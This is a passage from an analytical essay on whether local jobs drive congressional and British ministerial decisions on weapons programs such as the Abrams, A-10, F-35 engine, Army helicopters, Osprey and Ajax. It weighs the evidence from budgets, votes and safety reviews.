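The best evidence that local jobs mattered is an April 2012 letter in which 173 representatives urged the defense secretary to keep the tank work going. Davis reports that a quarter of them came from Ohio, Pennsylvania and Michigan, where many of the plant's suppliers were. Those states had 52 House seats at the time, so about 83 percent of their members signed, compared with about 34 percent of other members. That is a much bigger gap than most of the voting studies found. However, signing a letter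 is easy, and some 130 of the signers came from states with less at stake.

Davis also points to the timing of General Dynamics' donations. Its political action committee gave members of the four defense committees an average of about $7,000 a week. During the 2011 budget debate the Center for Public Integrity, a watchdog group, found five spikes that coincided with steps in the tank's progress through Congress, including weeks of about $20,000 in March and almost $40,000 in September. The company denied any connection. Campaigns also face quarterly fundraising deadlines in March and September, which could explain two of the spikes. Davis adds that almost 80 percent of the letter's signers had received money from the company, but does not say how many of the members who didn't sign also had.

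Even with these doubts, the Abrams is probably the clearest case of constituency politics among the major weapons. The Army objected on record for three years, and the defense secretary and the White House eventually backed the Army publicly. The funding would probably have stopped without the plant's defenders.

### Transport planes and submarines

According to Davis, Congress added $785 million to the fiscal 2007 budget for three C-17 transport planes that the Air Force said it did not need. California's delegation rallied support for the planes to preserve 5,500 jobs and Southern California's last production line for fixed-wing aircraft. The Navy had to accept two extra ships the same year, at a cost of $456 million. Congress kept adding C-17s in later budgets, and the Air Force, which had planned to stop at 180, ended up with 223.

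Davis tells a similar story about the Seawolf, which the Navy designed to hunt the newest Soviet submarines. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President George H. W. Bush tried to end the program after one submarine. Electric Boat, the General Dynamics shipyard in Groton, Connecticut, warned of mass layoffs, and a House subcommittee restored $2 billion for a second. Four days later, the shipyard still sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,900 workers.

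The third Seawolf submarine cost $3.7 billion. Davis cites an estimate that it saved 5,000 jobs for three years, at about $240,000 per job per year. But it is a poor example of Congress overruling the Pentagon, because the Clinton administration itself chose to build it, in a 1993 review of defense policy, to keep the country's submarine industry alive.

### The A-10

The A-10 is a slow, heavily armored jet that the Air Force bought in the 1970s to support troops on the ground. In 2014 the Pentagon proposed to retire all of them, which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel said would save $3.5 billion over five years. The Air Force argued that other jets could do the work and that the A-10 would not survive against modern air defenses. Congress responded by repeatedly barring the Air Force from retiring the A-10.

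Local interest explains some of this. Senator John McCain of Arizona, a leading defender of the A-10, had a large A-10 base at Tucson to protect. But Senator Kelly Ayotte, another leading defender, came from New Hampshire, which had no A-10 base. Her husband had flown the plane, and many soldiers credited it with saving their lives. In 2016, legislators with bases to protect also asked for more testing, and Congress made the A-10's retirement depend on a flight comparison with the F-35 run by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office.

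Congress began to let the A-10 fleet shrink in fiscal 2023. When the Air Force asked to retire the remaining 162 aircraft in fiscal 2026, the NDAA required it to keep 103. In April 2026 the Air Force itself extended the A-10's service to 2030. The House Armed Services Committee then voted 44 to 12 for a bill with measures to keep the A-10 ready for combat until 2030 and to test autonomous aircraft that might eventually take over its mission (Scanlon, 2026, *House panel backs A-10 Warthog through 2030, eyes autonomous successors*).

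The extension did less for Arizona than its politicians had hoped. *A-10 extension won't save Arizona's Warthog mission, Air Force says* (McKee, 2026) reported that most of the aircraft's supporting infrastructure would disappear even though the plane would stay in service. In July Representative Abe Hamadeh of Arizona introduced the BRRRRT Act, named after the sound of the A-10's gun. *The BRRRRT Act would keep more Warthogs flying* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that the bill would require the Air Force to keep at least 126 of the planes and rebuild the maintenance depot, pilot training and weapons course it had spent a year dismantling. Hamadeh's district, in the Phoenix suburbs, has no A-10 base, but the bill's cosponsors include members from Georgia and Missouri, which have the last two.

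A ban on retiring an aircraft is therefore weaker than it looks, because a service can cut back the training and repairs that keep the aircraft useful without formally retiring it. A service can also fall short of a minimum fleet size. Stassis (2026), in *Congress may alter Air Force fighter structure*, reported that the Air Force had fewer than the required minimum of 1,145 fighters.

### The F-22 and the F-35's second engine

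The Air Force once wanted 381 F-22s, its most advanced fighter. In April 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced that production would end at 187. Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, said the program supported 95,000 jobs in 44 states. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted narrowly to add $1.75 billion for seven more jets, and President Obama promised to veto any bill that funded them.

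On July 21, 2009, the Senate voted 58 to 40 for an amendment to remove the money. Its sponsors were Carl Levin, the committee's Democratic chairman, and McCain, who had lost the previous year's election to Obama. Local interests clearly influenced some votes. Christopher Dodd, a Democrat from Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney made the plane's engines, voted against the amendment even though Obama, a president of his own party, supported it.

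The Air Force was divided over the F-22, so the case is a poor example of a service getting its way. Its top leaders publicly supported Defense Secretary Gates's plan to stop at 187 fighters, but the general in charge of its combat aircraft had written that 187 were too few for the national strategy. His letter went to a senator from Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the F-22. If Congress had bought more, it would have overruled Gates but given many Air Force officers what they wanted.

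The dispute over the F-35's engine lasted longer. Pratt & Whitney made the main engine, and Congress paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop an alternative, reasoning that a second engine would lower the price through competition and reduce the risk of one fault grounding the whole fleet. The Pentagon tried to drop the alternative every year from fiscal 2007 onward, and Congress restored the money each time. In May 2010 the House voted 231 to 193 to keep it.

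In February 2011 the House reversed itself and voted 233 to 198 to cut $450 million for the engine. General Electric built engines near Cincinnati, close to the district of the new Republican Speaker, John Boehner. Tom Rooney, a Republican from Florida, where Pratt & Whitney had a large operation, proposed the cut. The Pentagon terminated the contract in April, and in December the two companies gave up their own efforts to continue.

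### Why some programs survived

| Program | Presidential opposition | Position inside the Pentagon | Competing interests in Congress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-17, fiscal 2007 | No veto threat in Davis's account | Air Force opposed | Programs that lost money to pay for it | Congress bought more |
| F-22, 2009 | Explicit veto threat | Leaders opposed more planes, a senior general dissented | The F-35, also from Lockheed | Production ended |
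| F-35 second engine, 2007–2011 | Veto threats, but Obama signed a bill funding it in 2009 | Leaders opposed | Pratt & Whitney's districts | Funded for years, then ended |
| Abrams upgrades, fiscal 2012–2014 | White House objected | Army and defense secretary opposed | No rival tank maker | Congress added money |

Congress overrode the Pentagon on the Abrams tank even though Army leaders and the rest of the Pentagon agreed. Veto threats stopped further F-22 purchases but failed for two years to stop the F-35's alternate engine. A president must veto the whole defense bill to stop one item, so a veto threat over a few hundred million dollars is hard to believe. Obama made the F-22 a public test of whether Congress would accept any cuts, which made it harder for him to back down.

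Rival districts probably mattered most for the engine, because funding General Electric threatened Pratt & Whitney plants. This gave some members a strong local reason to oppose the program, which is unusual in distributive politics. Lockheed was also in an unusual position. It stood to lose F-22 work, but Gates was speeding up purchases of its F-35, so it had good reasons not to fight the Pentagon very hard.

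The political mood had also changed, as many of the Republicans who entered the House in 2011 had campaigned on cutting spending. The Pentagon had made nearly the same case against the engine the previous May and lost the vote. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they show that a weapon can be cancelled even when it supports many jobs.

### How often does Congress accept a cut?

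Davis argues that the reasons members of Congress usually give for their changes, such as national security or the health of the defense industry, rarely have much to do with those changes, and that in most cases members are protecting local jobs. His evidence cannot support "most", because he chose all three of his cases knowing that Congress had intervened. The cases are Digital Fusion's earmarks, the Abrams and the Seawolf, each matched to a common explanation.

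To test whether jobs explain which programs Congress rescues, a researcher would need a list of every cut the Pentagon proposed, with the jobs at stake and what Congress did about each one. The rescued programs alone are not enough. Suppose the Pentagon proposes to end 50 programs and Congress rescues ten, each with a factory in an influential member's district. If the other 40 did too, jobs cannot explain why Congress rescued these ten.

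No complete list of that kind seems to exist, but partial counts suggest that Congress accepts most cuts. Gates said in May 2011 that in two years the Pentagon had canceled, capped or ended more than 30 programs that would have cost over $300 billion to complete. In its fiscal 2022 budget, the Air Force asked to retire 201 aircraft of eight types. Congress blocked the retirement of 42 A-10s but allowed most of the others.

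The Army's recent record is similar. In February 2024 it decided to cancel the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, a new scout helicopter that Bell and Lockheed's Sikorsky were competing to build. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the decision as part of a wider change in Army aviation that put more money into drones. In 2025 the Army proposed giving up many older systems at once under its Army Transformation Initiative. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators Back Army ATI Cuts But Knock 'Disjointed Rollout'* reports that the Senate Appropriations Committee accepted most of these cuts. The committee objected to ending development of a new helicopter engine, and it says the final fiscal 2026 bill provided $175 million to continue that work.

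These counts may overstate how willing Congress is to accept cuts. Officials may not propose cuts they expect Congress to reject, so the weapons with the strongest local support would not be counted. Some cuts also go through because the Army compensates those who lose work or funds projects that benefit others. DiStefano (2024) reported that when the Army canceled FARA, it moved money to upgrades for as many as 425 Chinook helicopters. Local officials said this could keep Boeing's plant in Ridley Park, Pennsylvania, busy for 20 years.

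Jobs probably help explain which cuts Congress rejects, but most cuts seem to go through. This matters for AI because someone who reads only about the Abrams and the A-10 would expect Congress to fight for nearly any system with a local supplier.

### What if the services are wrong?

Calling these decisions overrides doesn't settle who was right. Davis treats them as damaging to national defense, but several give some support to the more favorable view of congressional intervention in Lindsay's 1991 book.

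Supporters of the A-10 argue that the Air Force has long cared more about air combat and bombing than about supporting soldiers, who belong to a different service. It was already planning to replace the plane before the 1991 Gulf War, in which A-10s destroyed large numbers of Iraqi vehicles. Scanlon notes that in 2026 the Air Force still had not identified an aircraft to take over the job. On this view, Congress was protecting soldiers from a decision whose consequences the Air Force would not bear. The Air Force makes a serious counterargument that the A-10 worked well in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy had few air defenses, but could get its pilots killed in a war with China.

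Later orders made the case for keeping the Lima plant open look stronger than it had in Odierno's testimony. The Army went on to order hundreds of upgraded tanks, and Poland bought 250 new ones in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. If the plant had closed, it would have had to hire and train workers again before filling those orders. The orders don't prove that the upgrades of 2012 to 2014 were worth the money, though, since the Army had planned to restart work in 2017 anyway.

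Congress can also be more skeptical of a weapon than the service that wants it. Judson (2023), in *Lawmakers demand Army justify pursuit of new attack recon helicopter*, reported that House members wanted to restrict the Army secretary's travel budget until the Army produced an analysis of alternatives to the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft (FARA). Eight months later the Army dropped the aircraft, citing what it had learned from the war in Ukraine.

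A member of Congress may defend a plant for selfish reasons and still turn out to be right about the weapon it makes. In these cases Congress mostly rejected forecasts about future wars, and the services often get such forecasts wrong.

### Did old weapons crowd out new ones?

Davis argues that Congress pays for unwanted weapons by cutting newer technology, because existing programs already provide jobs and new ones do not yet. If so, this would matter a great deal for AI. His main example is Future Combat Systems, the Army's plan to equip its brigades with crewed and uncrewed vehicles linked by a network. He says that Congress cut the program by 25 percent in fiscal 2007, the year of the extra C-17s, and that further cuts eventually led to its cancellation. The Navy's littoral combat ship, an airborne laser and a new nuclear warhead also lost funding in fiscal 2007.

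The cut to Future Combat Systems was probably smaller than Davis says, since the Army requested about $3.7 billion and received about $3.4 billion. The program's estimated cost had grown from about $92 billion in 2003 to more than $160 billion, and GAO had warned repeatedly that the Army was relying on immature technology. Gates, not Congress, canceled the vehicles in 2009, because he thought their design did not reflect what the Army had learned about roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

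This was not simply a contest between an old industry and a new one, since Boeing built the C-17 and also led the work on Future Combat Systems. New programs can attract defenders long before they reach full production. Around 1990, Congress saved the V-22 tiltrotor when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney tried to cancel it. In 2026, scores of lawmakers from both parties asked the administration to keep funding the MV-75, a new Army tiltrotor from Bell, according to Aviation Week's *Lawmakers Call For Pentagon, OMB Support For U.S. Army's MV-75*.

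Still, Davis is right that buying an unwanted weapon takes money from other programs. He reports that the 2013 tank upgrades took money from Army aviation and a battlefield communications network. If this happens often, constituency politics would tend to slow the purchase of autonomous weapons and protect the crewed vehicles they might replace, at least until factories are building the new weapons.

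### Helicopters in 2026

In April 2025, Hegseth ordered the Army to "overcome parochial interests", according to the Congressional Research Service's *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organizational Proposals* (2026). The Army's fiscal 2027 request then proposed cutting purchases of its three main helicopters from about $1.9 billion to about $250 million. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth* (2026) reports that Black Hawk funding would fall from $913 million to $39.3 million, Chinook funding from nearly $629 million to $210 million, and Apache funding from $361.7 million to $1.5 million. The Army also requested about $1.27 billion for drones, according to Ryan's *Army Plans to Cut Nearly 650 Crewed Aircraft* (2026).

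Representative Rosa DeLauro of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, challenged Hegseth about the cuts at a hearing in May. Her district contains Sikorsky's Black Hawk factory. John Carter, a Texas Republican, worried that the Army would not have enough aircraft to carry heavy cargo. Hegseth answered that the Pentagon was "taking another look" and conceded that parts of the plan had assumed future aircraft "that may not be there yet".

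On May 14, DeLauro and Strong (2026) and 41 other House members sent Hegseth a letter. Dale Strong is a Republican from Huntsville, Alabama, where the Army manages its helicopters. Four of Connecticut's five representatives signed, compared with about 9 percent of members from other states. Mary Gay Scanlon, whose Pennsylvania district includes the Chinook plant, also signed. So the signers included members with factories to protect.

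However, the letter does not mention jobs in any particular district or demand that the Army reverse the cuts. It argues that the country could lose suppliers and skilled workers it would need in a long war, and asks for a briefing and a written report within 90 days. Davis would call this a cover for local interests. But the argument is not obviously false, because the Army itself planned to address the problem by relying on foreign sales and reinvestment to keep the manufacturers healthy, according to Breaking Defense's *Army to rely on FMS, reinvesting to ensure helicopter manufacturers stay 'healthy'* (2026).

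Hegseth also seems to have made his remark two days before the letter, so the letter did not prompt it, although questions from members like DeLauro may have. The following week, the Army's acting chief of staff, General Christopher LaNeve, confirmed that the Army was reviewing its whole aviation plan, according to Defense Daily's *Army Relooking At Its 'Whole Aviation Transformation' Plan, Acting Chief Tells Lawmakers*.

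House committees then proposed to restore some of the money. The House Appropriations Committee included $493 million for more Black Hawks and $456 million for more Chinooks. If those sums are in addition to the Army's request, they would restore more than half of what the Army had cut from the three helicopters. The House Armed Services Committee also supported more Black Hawks and Chinooks but added nothing for the Apache, according to Defense Daily's *HASC's FY '27 NDAA Adds More Black Hawks, Chinooks For Army*. These additions were not final. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reported in August that only three of the four House and Senate committees had drawn up their versions of the budget.

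Reports that the Army had reversed its helicopter cuts were premature. According to Ryan, the Army still expected in late November 2026 to have 647 fewer crewed aircraft in fiscal 2027 than in fiscal 2025, a cut of about 17 percent, and planned to buy no Black Hawks and one Chinook a year through fiscal 2029. The House's NDAA would restrict the Army from disbanding two reserve helicopter brigades with 180 aircraft, but LaNeve had testified in May that the Army had already cut those units by half.

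## When the objection was about safety, did local jobs prevail?

In three well-documented cases, weapons drew serious safety warnings, but there is no proof in any of them that local jobs outweighed the judgment of the people who had to use the weapon. Accidents involving the V-22 Osprey, a US aircraft, had killed 65 people by July 2025. It had strong defenders in the districts that built it, but the Marines who flew it wanted it too. British soldiers reported that the Ajax armored vehicle was making them ill. Ajax has survived, probably more because of the cost of starting again than because of the jobs in Wales. The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests in 1985, and the Pentagon canceled it.

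### Congress sided with the Marines over the Osprey

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to carry troops ashore faster and farther than its aging helicopters could. In April 1989 Dick Cheney, the new defense secretary, proposed canceling it as part of budget cuts. He objected that it cost too much for a narrow mission that helicopters could perform. He kept trying to end the program until 1992, and for a time declined to spend money that Congress had appropriated for it.

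The aircraft's main defenders had local reasons to support it. Curt Weldon, a Republican whose Pennsylvania district included Boeing's plant near Philadelphia, and Pete Geren, a Democrat from Fort Worth, Texas, where Bell worked on the aircraft, helped lead the campaign in the House. Accounts of the dispute usually give the program about 2,000 suppliers in more than 40 states. *V-22 Program Update* (Dougherty and Walsh, 2026), a statement to Congress by two officers responsible for the aircraft, lists far fewer: Bell, Boeing, the engine maker Rolls-Royce and more than 30 other companies supply its 60,000 orderable parts. The larger figure presumably includes the firms that sell to those companies. A member whose district made a few small parts had much less at stake than Weldon or Geren.

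But the Marines wanted the Osprey as much as its manufacturers did. Their commandant, General Alfred Gray, accepted Cheney's decision as an order, but when members of Congress asked, he told them the Corps still needed the aircraft. Congress also commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. In 1990 the institute concluded that the Osprey was better value than the helicopters. Congress therefore overrode Cheney and sided with the Marines, who would fly the aircraft.

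Nobody had died in an Osprey when Cheney first tried to cancel it. In June 1991 a prototype with miswired controls crashed on its first flight, causing minor injuries. In July 1992 another had an engine fire and fell into the Potomac River, killing all seven people on board. The Marines and Congress continued to support the aircraft after both crashes.

Three months after the Potomac crash, the administration dropped its opposition and signed a contract for a redesigned aircraft. It was an election year, Bill Clinton had endorsed the Osprey, and Texas and Pennsylvania together had 55 electoral votes. This may be the best evidence that local jobs affected the outcome, though if so, they influenced the White House as well as Congress.

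### The testers' verdict in 2000

The Osprey program faced its most serious challenge in 2000, as the Navy, which manages it, prepared to approve full production. In April an Osprey on a test mission crashed at Marana, Arizona, killing 19 Marines. It had been descending too fast with too little forward speed, so one rotor sank into its own downwash and lost lift, and the aircraft rolled over. GAO, the congressional audit office, later found that the program had cut its planned tests of such descents from 103 flight conditions to 49, and had flown only 33.

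In November the testers at DOT&E reported that the Osprey was operationally effective but not operationally suitable. It could do its job when it worked, but it broke down too often and needed too much maintenance. The Navy's own testers had been more favorable.

On December 11, before the Navy had decided on full production, another Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing four more Marines. A hydraulic line had leaked, and a software fault made the aircraft harder to control each time the pilots tried to reset the system.

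Weeks later, an anonymous letter and a secret recording revealed that the commander of the Marines' Osprey training squadron had told subordinates to falsify maintenance records. The false entries made the aircraft look more reliable while the production decision was pending. The Corps removed the commander, and investigators did not link the records to either crash. This was the best-known attempt to hide the Osprey's problems, and there is no sign that a legislator asked for it.

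Nobody overrode DOT&E at this point. The Pentagon grounded the fleet and put off full production. In April 2001, an independent panel advised keeping the aircraft but building it slowly while engineers corrected the faults. In the fiscal 2002 NDAA, Congress then held production to the minimum needed to keep the line open until the defense secretary certified that tests had shown the hydraulics and software to be fixed. Bell and Boeing rerouted the hydraulic lines and rewrote the software. After new tests satisfied DOT&E in 2005, the Pentagon approved full production.

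Slow production protected both the factories and the crews, so legislators from Texas and Pennsylvania could easily accept it as a compromise. The public record can't rule out that their support may have already made cancellation impossible, leaving repair as the only option. But the Marines still wanted the aircraft after losing 23 people in eight months, and Cheney, by then vice president, did not get it canceled either.

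### Four more fatal accidents

The Osprey began operational service with the Marines in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *V-22 Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counts 30 deaths before then and 35 after. Four accidents since 2022 killed 20 service members and injured another 20. Failed parts were the primary cause of at least two of those accidents.

In June 2022 an Osprey crashed in California, killing five Marines. Clutches between its engines and rotors had slipped and then re-engaged with a jolt, causing damage that made the aircraft impossible to control at low altitude. The program had recorded 19 such events in all, many of them in 2022. Investigators still did not know the root cause, but the events occurred in aircraft whose clutch assemblies had flown more than 800 hours. The Navy then ordered crews to replace any clutch that had reached 800 hours.

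In November 2023, a gear broke inside the left gearbox of an Air Force Osprey off Japan. The left rotor lost its lift, the aircraft rolled over, and all eight people on board died. Investigators also faulted the pilot for not landing sooner after several warnings of metal chips in the oil. Citing documents, Head (2024) reported in *Flawed metal & failed communication* that the crash reflected a persistent manufacturing problem. The gearbox steel could contain small impurities that cracks can grow from.

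The Osprey's safety record varies by service and by which accidents are counted. Class A accidents, the most serious, involve a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2 million in damage. Class B accidents are the next most serious.

| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Marine Corps | Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| Osprey, Class A, fiscal 2015–2024 | 2.56 | 11.55 |
| All the service's aircraft, Class A, fiscal 2015–2024 | 2.67 | 1.65 |
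| Osprey, Class A and B, fiscal 2015–2022 | 8.58 | 50.58 |
| Osprey, Class A and B, fiscal 2023–2024 | 13.93 | 88.74 |

The Marine Osprey's rate of the worst accidents is about average for Marine aircraft, which helps explain why the Corps still trusts it. The Air Force version's rate is seven times that service's average, but the Air Force has only about 50 of them, flying hard special operations missions, so a few accidents change the rate a lot. Both versions look worse once Class B accidents are included. Moldafsky (2026) notes in *Osprey Aircraft*, testimony on a December 2025 GAO report, that the Air Force Osprey had the highest rate of 37 aircraft types in five of nine years. The Marine version was among the ten worst of 21 Navy and Marine types in nine of ten years.

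GAO also found that the program office had left known risks unresolved, with 34 of 79 risk assessments since 2010 still open or under observation. Of those 34, 28 did not involve general hazards such as bird strikes, and their median age was about nine years. Only one other Navy or Marine aircraft had more unresolved risks that could kill someone or destroy the aircraft.

Mechanics and aircrew told GAO about heavy workloads and inexperienced colleagues. Osprey units had listed such problems among their top safety issues, but the program office ruled that they were outside its scope because staffing and training are the individual services' responsibility. Investigators of the Japan crash said the office had also failed to share earlier findings about the gearbox.

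Officials gave GAO several reasons for the delays, including difficult engineering, shifting priorities and trouble getting the services to agree on funding. The delays would be surprising if local interests drove spending on the Osprey, because Bell and Boeing would have done much of the repair work. In January 2023, seven months after the California crash, the two companies received a $12.7 million contract to design a new clutch assembly. The Pentagon expected the whole program to cost $55.7 billion. The old problems seem to have persisted because nobody was responsible for finishing the repairs, rather than because a legislator was protecting a factory.

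In its own review, released in December 2025, the Navy judged the aircraft airworthy under existing controls and made 32 recommendations. Dougherty and Walsh reported that 24 had been closed by February 2026. In January the program began installing gearboxes made from cleaner steel. A redesigned clutch assembly was still in testing, but crews had flown more than 127,000 hours under the age limit without another clutch incident. The Pentagon also accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, which included sharing more safety information between the services and clarifying who is responsible for resolving risks.

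None of the services is giving up the Osprey. Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps welcomes delivery of final MV-22B Osprey*, reported that the Marines received their last one in July 2026, and the Navy hopes to keep the fleet flying through the 2050s. Crews also disagree about the aircraft. Copp (2024), in *Families balance grief with Osprey pilots' love for the aircraft*, described relatives of the dead who had to reconcile their loss with how much the pilots had loved flying it.

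### Ajax: the soldiers' warnings

Ajax comes closer to a conflict between jobs and safety, because soldiers were getting hurt inside the vehicles. General Dynamics builds this family of six tracked vehicles for the British Army, mainly for reconnaissance. The Ministry of Defence signed the main contract in 2014. According to *The Ajax programme* (2022), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, the Army was supposed to have its first usable squadron in July 2020.

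Members of Parliament went over the history in a January 2026 debate recorded in Hansard (2026), the official transcript. The Army's trials team raised concerns about noise and vibration in late 2019. Soldiers first reported symptoms of hearing loss in August 2020. In September, government scientists found an error in General Dynamics' measurements, which meant crews might have been overexposed. Ministers learned of the problem in November, but it did not appear in the program's quarterly reports until March 2021. The ministry halted the trials that June.

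In December 2021 a minister told Parliament that noise and vibration in the Ajax vehicles had exceeded the legal limit, and that the Ministry of Defence had repeatedly failed to act on warnings from expert advisers and soldiers (Hansard, 2021). *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review* (Sheldon, 2023), an inquiry by a senior lawyer, traced this failure to a culture in which managers softened bad news as it moved up the hierarchy. The government accepted the findings but stressed that the inquiry had not found that ministers or Parliament were misled, according to the BBC's *Systemic failures found in MoD Ajax vehicle review*.

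The Army resumed training in 2023 and declared Ajax ready for operations in September 2025. Before announcing this, Luke Pollard, the minister for defense readiness and industry, asked senior officials for written assurances and received a note describing Ajax as "demonstrably safe to operate". He made the announcement at the Merthyr Tydfil factory on November 5. The problem recurred on November 22, when 35 soldiers fell ill during an exercise on Salisbury Plain. One member of Parliament said some vomited and shook. The ministry later judged that two of the 35 had symptoms unrelated to Ajax.

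Pollard stopped all training with Ajax, and stopped trials too after another soldier fell ill in December. Markson (2026) reported in *'Angry is an understatement'* that Pollard withdrew the vehicle's operational status in January 2026 and removed the official in charge of the program. The minister's own review had found that staff did not pass safety problems high enough up the organization.

Later investigations were more favourable to Ajax. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that the Army's safety team had found noise and vibration below legal limits during the exercise. The team blamed a combination of factors, including loose bolts, badly tensioned tracks, cold, poor air inside the vehicle, and differences in training. A panel of 51 outside experts agreed that Ajax was safe if crews operated and maintained it correctly, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The Armoured Cavalry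 Programme* (2026). The panel still made 41 recommendations. Ajax may not stay safe in a war, when crews have less time for maintenance.

A further review, published on November 30, 2026 by Jonathan Simcock, a specialist in large government projects, concluded that Ajax had been far below the standard needed for real operations when the Army declared it ready. The review called the vehicles "unreliable, impractical to train on, hard to operate, and difficult to maintain", as quoted in Felstead's *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (2026). All the program's leaders had changed since Sheldon's inquiry, yet Simcock found many of the same failures. *UK adds £2.2bn to Ajax budget after safety review* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that he found no evidence that leaders had knowingly hidden safety concerns from ministers. A senior general conceded that "we did not listen well enough".

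Lynch (2026) reported in *Troubled Ajax army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds* that the government kept Ajax anyway and added £2.2 billion to its budget, taking the total to about £8.5 billion. Pollard said that most of the extra money would pay for maintenance and support that the ministry had always planned, although headlines described it as money to fix the vehicle. The rest would go to improvements such as automatic track tensioners. In April, though, he had promised to make the improvements then planned within the existing budget.

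More of the four questions can be answered yes for Ajax than for the Osprey. The operators objected on safety grounds, but it is less clear whether ministers overrode them. Pollard announced in November 2025 that Ajax was ready because the Army's leaders had told him it was safe, and he had no warning in front of him to override. By the time he restarted deliveries in April 2026, the Army's investigators had found no single cause for the illnesses, and the expert panel later supported their view.

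### Did jobs in Merthyr Tydfil keep Ajax alive?

Thorpe's research on American districts would predict strong local pressure in a place like Merthyr Tydfil, a former iron and coal town in south Wales. In the January 2026 debate, its Labour MP, Gerald Jones, spoke for about 700 workers at the plant and described how heavy industry had vanished from the valleys. Other politicians put the number of workers at about 400. Al Carns, the armed forces minister, said that Ajax supported more than 4,100 jobs at over 230 companies across the country, and that ministers had kept in close contact with the Welsh government because the program mattered so much to south Wales.

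So ministers knew and cared about the jobs, but it is harder to show that the jobs changed what they did. British legislators can't add vehicles to the defense budget as members of Congress can, so local pressure has to work through ministers. In the debate, Welsh members mostly asked for the investigations to finish quickly, because delay worried workers and foreign buyers. None asked the Army to use a vehicle that its investigators had found unsafe. *Ajax Trail Pause* (Chadwick, 2025), a statement by a Welsh Liberal Democrat, asked for support for the workers if the government scrapped the program.

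The contractor's meetings with the government and the timing of the Ajax restart look more suspicious. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that "political channels" had asked for a delay to a statement on Ajax because of meetings within government and with the contractor. The statement that restarted deliveries came five days later, and nine days before an election to the Welsh parliament. However, the Army's investigation had just ended, which is enough to explain the timing. The meetings show that General Dynamics had access to the government, but not what it asked for or whether jobs came up.

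There is more evidence that the money already spent and the contract itself kept Ajax going. The National Audit Office reported that by December 2021 the ministry had paid General Dynamics £3.167 billion of a £5.522 billion contract for 589 vehicles, and had received 26. The contract works out at about £9.4 million per vehicle, including design and some support. If the ministry had started again at that price, the remaining £2.355 billion would have bought about 250 vehicles, or about 500 at half the price. Finishing Ajax therefore looked cheaper than replacing it to anyone who thought engineers could fix the noise and vibration, even without considering jobs in Wales.

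Recovering the money would have changed that calculation, but it was not simple. The contract set a firm price, and the UK Defence Journal's *UK says General Dynamics currently not in breach on Ajax* reported the ministry's view that the company had not broken the contract. Cancellation could have meant years in court. The auditors also found that the payment terms had encouraged the company to keep building vehicles while the faults remained.

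The ministry had decided even earlier that continuing was the best value. Its most senior civil servant approved the existing approach in an October 2020 assessment (Lovegrove, 2020), two months after soldiers first reported hearing problems.

The Army had no ready replacement either. Ben Obese-Jecty, the Conservative who opened the debate, had criticized Ajax for months but said the Army could not scrap it because there was "no plan B" and buying the rival CV90 would take most of a decade. Mark Francois, another Conservative and a longtime critic, called Ajax "too big to fail" because so many generals, officials and company directors had staked their careers on it. Those career interests are separate from the interests of voters in Merthyr Tydfil. *Lessons from the Ajax Programme*, from the London defense institute RUSI, also divides the blame among the ministry, the Army, the procurement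 agency and industry.

Conservative ministers kept Ajax going after the 2021 halt, although they had little hope of winning Merthyr Tydfil, which has elected Labour members for decades. Labour ministers, with several seats in the area to defend, made the same choice in 2026. This rough comparison suggests that the local vote was not decisive, though the Conservatives had national reasons to want factory jobs in Wales.

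Obese-Jecty also pointed out that the factory had only about 18 months of Ajax work left. Scrapping the vehicle would have ended those jobs early, but keeping it could not save them for long without foreign orders or a support contract. General Dynamics now has the support contract, so the local stake in future decisions about Ajax may be larger.

Local jobs probably had more influence on where General Dynamics assembled Ajax. All the hulls came from Spain, and Francois said the coalition government of 2010 to 2015 chose Merthyr Tydfil as the place to turn them into finished vehicles. Assembly problems later contributed to the vehicle's poor quality, but the record does not show that assembly in a different town would have gone better.

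### The Sergeant York failed its tests

In the late 1970s the US Army wanted a gun that could travel with its tanks and shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Ford Aerospace, based in Newport Beach, California, won the contract in 1981. To save time, it combined existing parts, mounting two 40-millimeter guns on an old tank chassis and adapting a radar from the F-16 fighter. The radar had trouble telling aircraft from clutter near the ground. At a 1982 demonstration, the guns reportedly swung toward the reviewing stand and guests dived for cover.

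The Army defended the weapon, called the Sergeant York, and planned to buy 618. Critics in Congress, notably Oregon Republican Denny Smith, publicized its poor test results. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held up further orders until the gun had gone through more realistic trials. In 1985 crews operated it against aircraft in simulated battles, and testers fired it at drones.

Congress had created DOT&E two years earlier, and the Sergeant York was one of the first major weapons it reviewed. DOT&E found that the Sergeant York did not protect friendly troops adequately, although it was better than the older gun it would replace. It also found the weapon unsuitable for service because it was out of action too often. Weinberger canceled the program in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. He said the small improvement the weapon offered was not worth the cost of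 completing the program.

This was a defeat for both the Army, which wanted the weapon, and Ford, which made it. Congress could have restored the money, as it later did for the Osprey, but it did not. Leaving the program unfunded was easier than it would have been for the Osprey or Ajax, for three reasons. Orange County had a large and varied economy, so Ford's factory mattered less there than a plant does in Merthyr Tydfil. The Army could keep using its older guns and missiles. New Soviet helicopters were also expected to carry missiles that could hit tanks from beyond the Sergeant York's range, a problem that repairing the radar would not have solved.

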